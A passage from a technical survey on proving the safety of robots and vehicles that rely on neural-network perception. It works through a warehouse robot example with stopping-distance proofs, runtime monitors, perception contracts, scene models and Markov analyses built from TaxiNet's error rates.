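
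Another version covers robots with a limited field of view. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, and it is responsible only for obstacles that were visible when it chose its path. If someone comes from outside that area and hits the robot, they are at fault under this definition. Mitsch and colleagues consider it suitable for structured spaces such as roads with lanes. It suits a warehouse less well, since people step out from between shelves without looking.

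Mitsch and colleagues also proved that passive safety survives several kinds of error, provided that each error has a known limit. Applying their formulas to the warehouse robot shows how much distance each one costs:

| Error allowed | Separation needed at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 2.97 m |
| Robot's position wrong by up to 5 cm | 3.02 m |
| Robot's measured speed wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 3.20 m |
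| Brakes deliver only 80 percent of their force | 3.56 m |

Even the smallest of these errors uses up the 3 cm margin in the 3 m trip distance. Weak brakes add much more to the required distance, because the robot takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking in the meantime.

The limits must always hold. Mitsch and colleagues note that if an engineer uses a limit that holds 95 percent of the time, the guarantee also becomes probabilistic. They model error in the robot's own position and leave explicit treatment of errors in the measured distance to future work, which they expect to be easier. Their summary of the formulas includes an extra term for a sensor that fails intermittently, but they state no theorem for it. None of these error models covers an obstacle that the robot never detects.

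### From a proved model to running code

Mistakes can still enter when someone turns the proved formula into software. For example, a table in the paper by Mitsch and colleagues gives 0.61 m as the distance that a robot needs at 1 m/s when obstacles can also move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 s. That is the value for stationary obstacles. The proved formula gives 1.70 m, so a robot programmed with the table's value would be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

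ModelPlex, a method implemented in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, avoids this step by deriving the check from the model. The model is unsuitable as a program because it leaves choices open and contains differential equations, so ModelPlex converts it into a formula of ordinary arithmetic that a robot can evaluate in every cycle. It also proves that the conversion is correct. The formula serves as a runtime assurance monitor for any controller, including a neural network.

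A controller monitor compares the values before and after each decision to check whether the model allows that decision. For the warehouse robot, it would accept full braking, or staying still if the robot has already stopped. It would accept any other acceleration within the physical limits only if the distance passes the test. The version Mitsch and colleagues derived also checks that the obstacle's measured speed stays within V and that the controller has changed nothing else, such as the robot's recorded position.

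Fulton and Platzer also describe a model monitor, which additionally checks the robot's motion against the modelled physics. If the warehouse robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² from full speed, then 0.1 s later it should be moving at 1.35 m/s and should have travelled 14 cm. If the brakes delivered only 80 percent of that deceleration, it would be moving at 1.38 m/s. A model monitor can detect the difference if the speed sensor can distinguish 1.35 from 1.38 m/s.

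This warning comes late because weak brakes are detected only when the robot uses them. If a person was 3 m away when the reaction began, the robot already has less than the 3.56 m it needed. The warning is also late when a person runs. The monitor can report that a runner at 3 m/s exceeds the assumed limit of 1.6 m/s as soon as it has measured the speed, but a safe stop would have required 4.65 m. Braking is still sensible in both cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is enough. A brake test at the start of each shift would give more useful evidence about the brakes than an alarm during an emergency.

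Fulton and Platzer used both monitors to constrain reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. While the model monitor detects no deviation from the expected physics, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts, so it never enters a state that the model classes as unsafe. When the physics deviates, their algorithm lets the learner try any action. A refined version then rewards it for returning to conditions that match the model. In their experiments this brought the system back quickly, but the safety guarantee does not hold until the system returns. That gap is acceptable in a simulator, but a robot working near people should fall back on braking instead.

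### Rounding and other small errors

The proofs above use exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives a simple example in which an error in the sixth decimal place matters and a small safety margin doesn't absorb it.

A robot is at distance p from a wall and can only move forwards or stand still. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T, it may choose any speed v for which T·v ≤ p. It therefore cannot travel past the wall within one cycle, and the rule is provably safe in exact arithmetic. The rule can fail if the actual speed differs even slightly from the chosen speed. At the wall, the robot chooses zero, but its actual speed may be slightly above zero, in which case it moves into the wall.

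Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can recur in every cycle. If the command "zero" produces 1 mm/s, the robot creeps forwards 3.6 m in an hour, and the rule gives it no way to undo the error. Teuber and colleagues repair the rule by letting the robot reverse and by requiring p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible speed error. A real robot might use a parking brake instead, but then the model has to include it.

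To find such weaknesses systematically, Teuber and colleagues treat control as a game between two players, traditionally called Demon and Angel. Demon chooses the robot's actions, and Angel chooses the errors and everything that the environment does. The errors can affect the sensor reading, the calculation or the execution of the command, again within fixed limits. A rule is robust if Demon always has a permitted action that keeps the robot safe, whatever Angel does. A particular controller must meet a stricter condition, because every action it chooses has to keep the robot safe despite Angel's errors. Teuber and colleagues reduce both questions to formulas that a computer can decide.

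When they applied this to an adaptive cruise control system whose safety rule earlier researchers had proved, they found that the rule was not robust. It allowed the car to wait until only maximum braking could prevent a crash, so it depended on the brakes delivering exactly the maximum. They revised the rule, proved it again, and then verified a neural network controller with about 12,000 parameters against it. Allowing for errors raised the verification time from 2 to about 9 minutes. For two networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the time rose from 19 to 27 minutes for one and from 16 to 19 minutes for the other. These networks receive a few numbers such as relative position and speed, not images.

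Knowing how much error is safe also makes it possible to use faster, less precise arithmetic. For a version of the wall robot, Teuber and colleagues proved that speed and sensor errors of up to 0.25 were harmless. A standard 32-bit program had a worst-case rounding error of about 0.000005, far smaller than necessary. They generated a version that used at most 17 bits and needed 30 clock cycles per decision instead of 68. On a small robot with a slow processor, this can shorten the reaction time.

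### Choosing the rules for a welding cell

The warehouse robot has three modes and one hazard. Industrial robots that share a workspace with people have more modes and hazards, and working out the right response to every combination by hand is error-prone. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) use a computer to choose and check the responses.

Their example is a manufacturing cell at a British company, which the University of Sheffield rebuilt in its laboratory. An operator and a robotic arm exchange workpieces at a shared bench, and the arm takes them to a spot welder. The original cell had a range finder and a light barrier, and both triggered an emergency stop. Gleirscher and Calinescu replaced this single response with several graded ones, based on the safety modes that the standard ISO 15066 recommends:

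| Situation | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the bench at the same time | Robot stops but stays powered | Operator has left the bench |
| Operator reaches into the bench while the robot is elsewhere | Robot limits its force if it brings a workpiece | Operator has left the bench |
| Operator enters the guarded area while the robot or welder is active | Welder switches off, robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | Operator has left and confirmed a notification |
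| Operator is close to the welding spot while robot and welder are active | Welder switches off, robot stops but stays powered | Operator has left and someone has reset the cell |

They also list three accidents to prevent or make less severe: a hard collision, an injury from welding sparks, and a lighter contact between the arm and the operator. Each of the seven events can be inactive, active or mitigated, which gives up to 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, not counting the positions of the robot and the operator.

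A tool called YAP translates the hazards and possible responses into a Markov decision process. The safety controller makes some of the choices in this process, and each complete way of making them is a candidate controller. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can compute how likely each candidate is to lead to an accident and how well the work proceeds under it. Engineers can ask for the candidate that causes the least nuisance or gives the highest output among those that meet the safety requirements. The model can also include hazards that go undetected, for example because the range finder is faulty, so the comparison doesn't have to assume perfect sensors.

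This is a good way to manage many modes, but it leaves the stopping distance unproved. The model places the operator at one of four locations and lets the range finder read far, near or close. If the arm takes longer to stop than an operator takes to walk from near to close, the model checker won't detect the problem. Someone has to derive these zones from speeds and delays, as in the warehouse example, before the result applies to a real arm.

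### Where the proofs stop applying

Even when both proofs are correct, the robot can stop too late if a report is delayed or lost. The search through 27 combinations showed that the warehouse robot selects STOP after two missing reports. The distance proof assumed a reaction time of 0.2 s, which includes the wait for one frame. If a person comes too close just after a frame and the next report is lost, the robot reacts one cycle later, after up to 0.3 s. In the extra 0.1 s, the robot and the person move 0.31 m closer together, so the robot needs 3.28 m, more than its trip distance of 3 m. Engineers can either make the robot stop after a single missing report, which causes more needless stops, or increase the trip distance to 3.3 m.

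A queue of images is more dangerous than a lost message. If each image waits half a second before the detector processes it, reports still arrive every 0.1 s and the watchdog stays at 0, but the reaction time is now 0.7 s and the robot needs 4.52 m. To catch this, the logic has to check when the camera took each image, as well as whether a report arrived. The watchdog must also run on hardware that keeps working when the main processor stalls. Mitsch and colleagues state more generally that without an upper limit on the reaction time, no robot is safe, because its controller might never run.

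The proof covers only the hazards included in the model. Gleirscher and Calinescu let engineers state which events must come before an accident. In their example, a hard collision requires exactly two of three listed causes to have occurred first. Such a rule keeps the model small and may well be right. But if one cause alone can lead to a real collision, the model leaves out that case and the model checker will underestimate the risk. In the warehouse, a model could omit the hazard of a person stepping out from behind a shelf 1.5 m ahead. No reaction at full speed can prevent that collision, so the robot has to slow down before blind corners. At 0.5 m/s, it needs only 1.04 m to stop.

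A proof can also establish the wrong requirement. A robot that never moves satisfies every safety property in this section. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that their robot can reach a waypoint and can cross an intersection, provided the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed and doesn't block the way forever. Passive safety can be the wrong requirement too, because it allows the robot to stop on a forklift route or in front of an emergency exit.

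*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) attributes the gap between such proofs and real autonomous systems to three assumptions. One is that the designer has a motion model accurate enough to predict the effect of every action. Mitsch and colleagues and Teuber and colleagues weaken this assumption by allowing bounded errors, so the model only has to be accurate to within a known amount. Fulton and Platzer had proposed another remedy, in which the robot carries several candidate models and takes only actions allowed by the monitors of all those that its observations haven't ruled out. This works only if one of the candidates is right. A warehouse robot with candidate models for wet and dry floors would keep the 3.56 m separation until its braking showed that the floor was dry.

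Another assumption is that the designer knows how every agent makes decisions. The model may leave those decisions open, but it has to include everything an agent might do. For collision avoidance, passive safety requires only a limit on people's speed and lets them walk in any direction. Proofs that the robot gets its work done have to assume much more about other agents, as the condition about the intersection shows.

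For learned perception, the most important assumption is that the system already knows the state of the world in the terms the proof uses. Fulton and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop at a stop sign. The formula includes the sign's position, and the proof holds for every position, but a real car has to find the sign in an image. Their program, FOSSIL, locates objects by comparing parts of the image with stored pictures, then applies a proved rule to the positions it finds. They tried it on the Atari game Road Runner, where the objects always look much the same, and acknowledge that nothing ensures the matching is reliable.

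Later work has only partly relaxed this assumption. The method of Teuber and colleagues allows for a sensor reading that is wrong by up to a fixed amount, such as a scanner measuring 2.40 m instead of 2.43 m. But when a detector misses a person in a grey jacket, it reports no position at all, so a proof cannot bound the distance between the reported position and the true one.

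## Limits on perception error that make the robot safe

A perception contract can limit how many frames in a row the detector may miss a person and how large the error in its reported distances may be. Engineers can work out both limits from the robot's speed and brakes without looking inside the network. Showing that a real camera and network stay within those limits is much harder.

### A contract for the warehouse robot

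Suppose the detector estimates the distance to each person it finds, and reports near if the smallest estimate is below a trip distance. The contract has two parts, which apply to anyone within the trip distance:

- The detector never misses the person in more than five consecutive frames.
- Whenever it finds the person, its estimate is within 0.3 m of the true distance.

At full speed the robot needs 2.97 m to stop before a walking person reaches it. Five missed frames add 5 × (1.5 + 1.6) × 0.1 = 1.55 m, and the error in the estimate adds 0.3 m. The trip distance therefore has to be 2.97 + 1.55 + 0.3 = 4.82 m, and the robot must be able to detect a person from that far away.

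We can check this with a person who walks straight towards the moving robot. In the worst case, the estimates are 0.3 m too long, so the person is 4.52 m away when the estimate would first fall below 4.82 m. The detector then misses five frames, and the gap shrinks to 2.97 m. The contract rules out a sixth miss, so the next frame produces a near report and the robot stops just in time. The 0.2 s reaction time already includes the wait for that frame.

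The safety logic must also hold STOP for at least 0.6 s after every near report. In its simple form it follows the latest report, so a miss after a near report would send the robot back to RUN. Holding for 0.6 s is long enough for the contract to guarantee another near report if the person is still approaching.

Engineers can trade the limits against each other and against speed. With the same 0.3 m error in the estimate, the robot needs these trip distances:

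| Misses allowed in a row | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 m | 3.27 m |
| 1 | 1.55 m | 3.58 m |
| 5 | 2.39 m | 4.82 m |
| 10 | 3.44 m | 6.37 m |
| 20 | 5.54 m | 9.47 m |

A contract that allows more missed frames is easier to keep in that respect, but it requires the detector to find people from farther away. A detector that may miss 20 frames has to find people from 9.47 m, where they appear about half as tall in the image as at 4.82 m. The robot will also stop for many people who were never going to come near it.

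The contract compares a person's true position with the detector's estimate and doesn't mention images. Mitra and colleagues point out that it therefore differs from an input-output specification, which a network verifier could check. They also warn against using one error limit everywhere. A single limit works in surroundings that change little, but it becomes too strict as conditions vary. In the warehouse, an error of 0.3 m matters for a person 4.8 m away, while an error of 2 m is harmless for someone at 12 m.

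### Working backwards from the safety requirement

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to derive the warehouse contract because the robot only has to brake. A steering controller responds to every estimate, and whether an error is harmful depends on the vehicle's position and heading. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) used a computer to find the error limits for such a controller in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

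The main example is a simulated small electric car driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. The lane detector LaneNet estimates the car's distance from the middle of the lane and the error in the car's heading. A standard steering rule turns these two estimates into a steering angle ten times a second. With perfect perception, the car stays in its lane because a combined measure of its distance from the middle and its heading error never grows from one step to the next.

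Hsieh and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 40, 80 or 160 parts and built a contract for each part. They first fitted a linear formula relating LaneNet's estimates to the true values, which captures any steady bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left. An optimisation program then searched for the estimate closest to the formula's value among those that would make the steering rule increase the combined error. No closer estimate would increase the error, so the distance to this one is the largest deviation the contract can allow.

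They then used a C program that contained the steering rule and the car's motion, with the contract in place of the camera and network. CBMC, a tool that checks C code against stated conditions, confirmed that the combined error never grows. This extra check is useful because code can differ from the formula, for instance where a programmer has to avoid division by zero. Computing the contracts took from 4.5 minutes for 40 parts to 23 minutes for 160.

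This proves that the car is safe if LaneNet keeps to the contract. Hsieh and colleagues consider it well beyond available techniques to prove formally that LaneNet does so, so they tested it instead. For each part, they took at least 300 simulated images and measured the share of LaneNet's estimates that fell within the contract, which they call the precision. In the finest division, precision exceeded 90 percent in several parts, and it rose when they tested only on two-lane roads instead of three types of road.

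Precision was close to zero in the middle of the lane, the safest place. A perfectly centred car has no error, so almost any wrong estimate makes the error grow and breaks the contract. This is a fault of the requirement, because a centred car can drift a little without danger. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, precision was no longer low in the middle. It remained low for cars that were already far to one side and pointing further outwards, where a wrong estimate is dangerous.

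The pattern was much the same for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops and estimates its position with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. The robot must stay within 0.38 m of the middle and within 30 degrees of the right heading. The tests covered five kinds of simulated field, from young corn to late-stage tobacco. As with the car, smaller parts gave higher precision.

A precision of 90 percent is far from a guarantee. At ten estimates a second, one estimate per second would fall outside the contract on average. Many of these may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover them. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the whole system is safe wherever precision is above 90 percent, reasoning that the contract probably covers everything the network does there. This conclusion is too strong, because a sound abstraction has to include every output. Elsewhere, they warn against reading precision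 as a probability of safety. They sampled positions and conditions evenly, but a real car encounters some far more often than others. The results are more useful for showing where the network needs to improve.

### Assumptions about sequences of estimates

The lane-keeping contract limits each estimate separately. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) generate conditions on whole sequences of estimates without needing data from the network.

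The example is an aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the coarsest model, the position is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right, so there are nine possible true states and nine possible estimates.

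A model checker first confirmed that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues then allowed any estimate in any state and searched for every sequence that ends in a violation. Their algorithm traces each violation back to the last point where a different estimate could have prevented it, and forbids the estimate made there. The sequences that remain form the *weakest assumption*, the least strict condition on perception that still makes the system safe. The modelled aircraft is safe with a given network if and only if the network always meets this condition.

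The algorithm also produces simpler rules for single images. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable:

- right of the line and pointing right, which is correct
- right of the line and pointing straight
- on the line and pointing right

All three make the controller steer left. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six of the nine are acceptable, and the three that would make it steer right are forbidden. TaxiNet can therefore be wrong often without endangering the aircraft, as long as its errors don't lead to the wrong command. The industrial partner in the study uses these rules to help set requirements for the network.

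The computation is fast. In the coarse model, which has three positions, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, and the algorithm reduced them to a 7-state assumption in under 0.1 s. With 101 positions, the network has 303 possible outputs and the combined model has 92,709 states. The algorithm took 82 s on a laptop to find a 301-state assumption for this larger model.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the assumption as a runtime monitor. A monitor has no access to the true state, so they generate a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. This works because the modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and its commands fully determine where it goes next. The monitor can in effect work out the aircraft's position from the commands and abort when the next one would lead to a violation. The model leaves out gusts of wind and slipping tyres, either of which would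 make the aircraft's position depend on more than its commands. The monitor is also restrictive. In simulations with TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability of an abort rose towards 1 over longer runs, although more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

The same approach gives the warehouse robot a useful contract but not a useful monitor. "Never miss a person in more than five frames in a row" is an assumption about sequences that a counter with a few states can represent. But the counter needs to start when a person is present, and the reports alone don't show whether one is. A monitor that relies only on the reports would have to forbid six clear reports in a row, so the robot would keep stopping in an empty warehouse.

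### Dividing up the images or the world

A contract becomes a theorem about the real robot only if someone proves that the camera and network satisfy it. Dividing all possible images into cells and checking the network on each one would take too many checks. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 360 × 200 × 3 = 216,000 numbers. Even if we split each number's range only into dark and bright, there are 2^216,000 cells, a number with about 65,000 digits. Almost all of these cells contain only noise that no camera would record.

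The images a robot actually receives depend on far fewer quantities. For a robot alone in a fixed room, they depend mainly on its two position coordinates and its heading. Dividing each of these three numbers into 100 steps gives a million cells, which is feasible to check. The verifier then needs a scene model, a mathematical description of the image the sensor produces in each state.

Sensor readings are easiest to model for a laser scanner in a room with straight walls. If a robot with a fixed heading is at position x and a wall stands at 5 m, the beam pointing straight at the wall measures 5 − x, and a beam at 60 degrees to it measures twice that, 10 − 2x. Both distances are linear in the robot's position as long as each beam keeps hitting the same wall. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, divided a robot's workspace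 into regions where all the distances are linear in this way. A neural network with ReLU units is also piecewise linear, so a solver can analyse the scanner and the network together. They used this analysis to build a finite model of the robot and compute the starting positions from which it avoids every obstacle.

The obstacles in that model are fixed polygons at known positions. A person walking through the room changes what the beams hit, and the formula doesn't work at all for a glass door. The method also avoids recognition, because the network receives distances and doesn't have to identify the obstacles.

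### Geometric models of the camera

A camera is harder to model than a scanner because perspective involves dividing by distance, which a network of threshold units can't do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, avoided the division for an aircraft that lands by camera. They described the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image, rather than in metres. In these coordinates, checking whether a line crosses a given pixel takes only additions, multiplications by constants and comparisons. This let them write the camera as a network with hand-set weights, using 68 units per pixel for each line.

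They attached this artificial camera to the control network, which has two layers of 128 units and flies the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, instead of an image, and outputs a command. They divided the positions into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cubes. A model checker then determined how much the command could vary within a cube without making the aircraft unsafe, and a network verifier checked that it never varied by more than that.

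The images in this study are only 16 by 16 black-or-white pixels, but building and checking the finite model took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each tested limit on the variation. The network verifier averaged 76 seconds per cube, so it would need about 86 hours for all of them. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues knew of no comparable case study with larger images.

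Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller passed, but the property was narrow. It required the aircraft to avoid one unsafe combination of position, height and pitch, and the model checker covered 20 steps, or 2 seconds of flight. The aircraft flew at constant speed and always pointed along the runway. The scene consisted of two lines, without clouds, shadows, lights or other aircraft, and the method can't handle image noise.

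Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) studied fuller scenes in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Geometric methods of this kind divide a three-dimensional scene into regions from which the camera sees exactly the same image, so the network needs to run only once per region. High resolution makes the regions tiny. With a focal length of 500 pixels, the edge of a shelf 5 m away moves by one pixel when the camera moves 1 cm sideways. With a hundred such edges in view, some pixel changes about every tenth of a millimetre that the camera moves.

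A later paper by Habeeb and colleagues uses interval images to handle larger regions. An interval image gives each pixel a range that covers every value the camera could record for it from anywhere in the region. These ranges don't capture how the values of different pixels depend on each other. If the shelf edge may lie anywhere in a band 20 pixels wide, the interval image also includes impossible pictures in which each pixel of the band is light or dark independently of its neighbours. The verifier has to prove the network safe for these pictures too, and may fail because of them.

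Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the 2023 method covers only one scene and one camera model. In a warehouse, the proof would hold for one arrangement of shelves and pallets under one kind of lighting, and someone would have to repeat it whenever a pallet moved.

### Scenes with moving parts

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, handle scenes in which several objects move in different ways. They divide the picture into objects and describe how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes. In their Acrobot example, a simulated arm with two links, if the first link's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, each pixel the link might cover gets upper and lower limits on its colour that are linear functions of the angle. This keeps the pixels connected to the state and, through it, to each other, whereas an interval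 image would lose this connection.

The method then overlays the objects, propagates the limits through the network to find the possible commands, and uses the equations of motion to find the possible next states. Repeating these steps gives a box at each time step containing every state the system could be in.

They tested it on three standard control problems, with six-layer networks that receive only the picture. The largest pictures were 100 by 100 pixels in colour, or 30,000 numbers, compared with 256 in the landing study. The time needed to bound the possible pictures, in seconds, was:

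| System | 10 × 10 pixels | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 4.32 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 2.48 | 4.83 | 5.96 | 17.28 |
| Two-link arm | 2.34 | 4.92 | 6.03 | 26.20 |

This is a large improvement, although the pictures are simple drawings of bars and boxes on a plain background. Estornell and colleagues obtained useful boxes for several time steps ahead, but the boxes widen as errors accumulate, especially for the second link of the arm. They report these boxes but do not prove, for example, that the pole stays upright indefinitely. The approach also requires a scene that divides cleanly into known objects. They describe it as suited to simulation and say that real-world use would require further guarantees about how closely the simulation matches reality.

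### Signs and markings of known shape

In all these methods, the proof covers a controller in a modelled scene. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) establishes the contract itself, a guaranteed limit on the error of a pose estimate. The guarantee applies to flat objects whose exact shape is known, such as traffic signs and runway markings.

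They describe a stop sign, for example, as eight polygons in a plane. They combine this description with the camera's properties to derive a model that computes the sign's black-and-white image from any camera position. As in the landing study, this model requires no training. It supplies the training images for a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, and it is also the basis for the error limit. Another stage finds the sign among other objects.

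The guarantee has three conditions:

- The whole sign must be in view.
- Camera positions that produce the same image must lie close together. A plain square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no network could tell those orientations apart, and the guarantee has to exclude them.
- The real image may differ from the computed one only by a limited amount of pixel noise.

The condition on pixel noise is the hardest to apply to the real world. Measurements are needed to determine whether a dirty or partly shaded sign stays within the noise limit. In tests with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates stayed within the certified limit for a traffic sign.

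This could help the warehouse robot locate itself, since the operator can put printed markers on the shelves. The error limit in the distance proof would then have a mathematical basis as long as the markers are clean and visible. It doesn't help the robot find people, who have no fixed outline and can't be described as polygons in a plane.

### Image generators in place of the camera

When nobody can write down the geometry of a scene, a network can learn it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) did this for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate a set of images, to produce plausible camera images for each position of the aircraft. According to Santa Cruz and colleagues, joining the generator to the controller makes it possible to compute where the aircraft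 can go.

A generator can reproduce worn paint, shadows and the texture of concrete, which a model made of lines and polygons leaves out, but it reproduces only the variety it learned. Estornell and colleagues object that the resulting sets may not include everything the real system can do, because a learned model produced the images. If the training photographs for the warehouse contain no one in a grey jacket, the generator may never produce such a person. The verifier can then prove the detector safe for every generated image even if the detector misses a real person in a grey jacket.

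The same objection applies to the braking-car study by Akinwande and colleagues. For now, the options are exact scene models, which are too simple for a warehouse, and generators whose realistic-looking images have no proven relation to the camera's images.

### Restricting the conditions of use

If engineers can't prove that a detector meets its contract in all conditions, they can look for the conditions in which it appears to do so. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions, builds a contract from data collected in them, and checks whether the contract fits the data and makes the system safe. If the contract fails either check, the engineers narrow the range and try again. They always keep at least one condition in which the system is known to work, which ensures that the search ends. Researchers have used the procedure to find the ambient light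 levels and sun angles at which a vision-based aircraft can land safely in simulation.

In the warehouse, such a search might show that the detector meets its contract under the ceiling lamps but not when low sun shines through the loading doors. The operator could close the doors at those hours or cap the robot's speed at 0.5 m/s. With the trip distance still at 4.82 m, the slower robot can tolerate 16 missed frames in a row instead of five, provided it also holds STOP longer after each near report.

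## Markov models of perception built from test data

Closing the loading doors makes the detector more likely to meet its contract, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. Engineers can instead accept that the detector will sometimes fail, count its errors on test images, and calculate the probability that such errors lead to an accident. The reliability of that probability depends on the number of images, where they came from, and how finely the model divides the world into states.

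### A table in place of the camera and the network

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models a taxiing aircraft that steers by TaxiNet's estimates. It replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true state. Combining this table with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion produces a Markov chain that PRISM can analyse.

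The model has five positions (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The limits are again 8 m and 35 degrees from the centre line. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which the researchers obtained by running TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
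|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each percentage becomes a transition probability in the Markov chain. Overall, TaxiNet gets the heading right in 70 percent of the images and the position in 62 percent.

The size of such a table depends on the number of cells, not the size of the network, so a network with billions of parameters is no harder to handle than a small one. Nobody has to specify what a taxiway looks like, because the images are already labeled. The method does depend on assumptions about the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will record in use, and that this mix of images never changes. Mitra and colleagues also stress that the data must match the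 operating conditions. The model draws a fresh error for every image, although real errors can persist from one image to the next. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent, and the paper notes that a single table for the pair would be more precise.

### Two steering decisions by hand

The tables are small enough that a reader can follow the aircraft through two decisions with a calculator. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. TaxiNet reports the position of an aircraft on the line as centre with probability 0.842, right with 0.148 and left with 0.010.

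If the reported position is centre, the controller steers against the reported heading, or goes straight if that heading is straight. If the reported position is left, the controller turns right unless the reported heading is already right, in which case it goes straight. The rule for the right side is the mirror image.

The correct first command is to go straight. Three combinations of reports produce it:

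- centre, pointing straight: 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.5684
- right, pointing left: 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.0450
- left, pointing right: 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.0002

These add up to 0.6136, so the first command is wrong with probability 0.386. The controller turns right with probability 0.266 and left with 0.121.

After a wrong right turn, the modelled aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. Another right turn takes it past the 35-degree limit. The controller makes that turn if TaxiNet outputs centre and pointing left, which has probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363, or a position on the left with a heading of straight or left, which adds 0.0005. The first wrong turn has probability 0.266 and the second 0.0368, so the probability of both is 0.266 × 0.0368 = 0.0098. The same failure on the left adds only 0.000005, so the aircraft fails within two decisions with probability about 0.0098.

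More than a third of first commands are wrong, but only about 1 percent of runs end in a heading failure at the second decision, because the controller usually corrects the mistake. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions, with a wrong turn and then two failures to correct it. According to the tables, the probability of that sequence is 0.0091.

More than 99 percent of both risks is on the right-hand side. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that TaxiNet seems to do better when the aircraft points left, perhaps because of where the camera is mounted. They also write that it makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing the two sides of the centre line. This is nearly true for position, with eight such images in their table, but not for heading. TaxiNet gave the heading as left for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed right, and this error accounts for nearly all of the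 0.0098.

A 1 percent risk in two decisions would be alarming in a real aircraft, but the model's cells are coarse, so a single wrong turn shifts both the aircraft's sideways position and its heading by a whole cell. The researchers plan to use finer cells and to check the model against hardware simulations.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that discards images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the values inside its last layers. They then used a decision-tree program to search for patterns in these values that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One pattern, a combination of eight conditions, matched 755 images, and the estimate was wrong for all of them. The guard compares each new image with the most common patterns. If one matches,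 the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 test images (82.1 percent). On these, TaxiNet's accuracy was 65.8 percent for position and 76 percent for heading, which looks like a modest improvement. The guard more than halves the most dangerous error, with the share of right-pointing images that TaxiNet reports as left falling from 10.7 to 4.8 percent. Repeating the hand calculation with the new tables gives a probability of 0.0043 for a heading failure within two decisions, less than half the earlier figure.

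Păsăreanu and colleagues found the probability of aborting to be very small. With a rejection rate of 17.9 percent, ten independent rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. That figure is too optimistic for a real taxiway, where glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. In the model, retaking images also takes no time, but a real aircraft keeps rolling while the system retakes them. The model also uses one pass rate for every state, although 95 percent of the left-pointing images passed and only 79 percent of the straight ones.

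### Using the table to choose the controller

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called DeepDECS. The guard rejects an image that fails its check, but DeepDECS keeps the image and gives the controller the result of the check along with the report. The designers compile a separate confusion matrix for each outcome. Two checks, such as a minimum confidence and a proof of local robustness, have four combined outcomes and therefore need four matrices.

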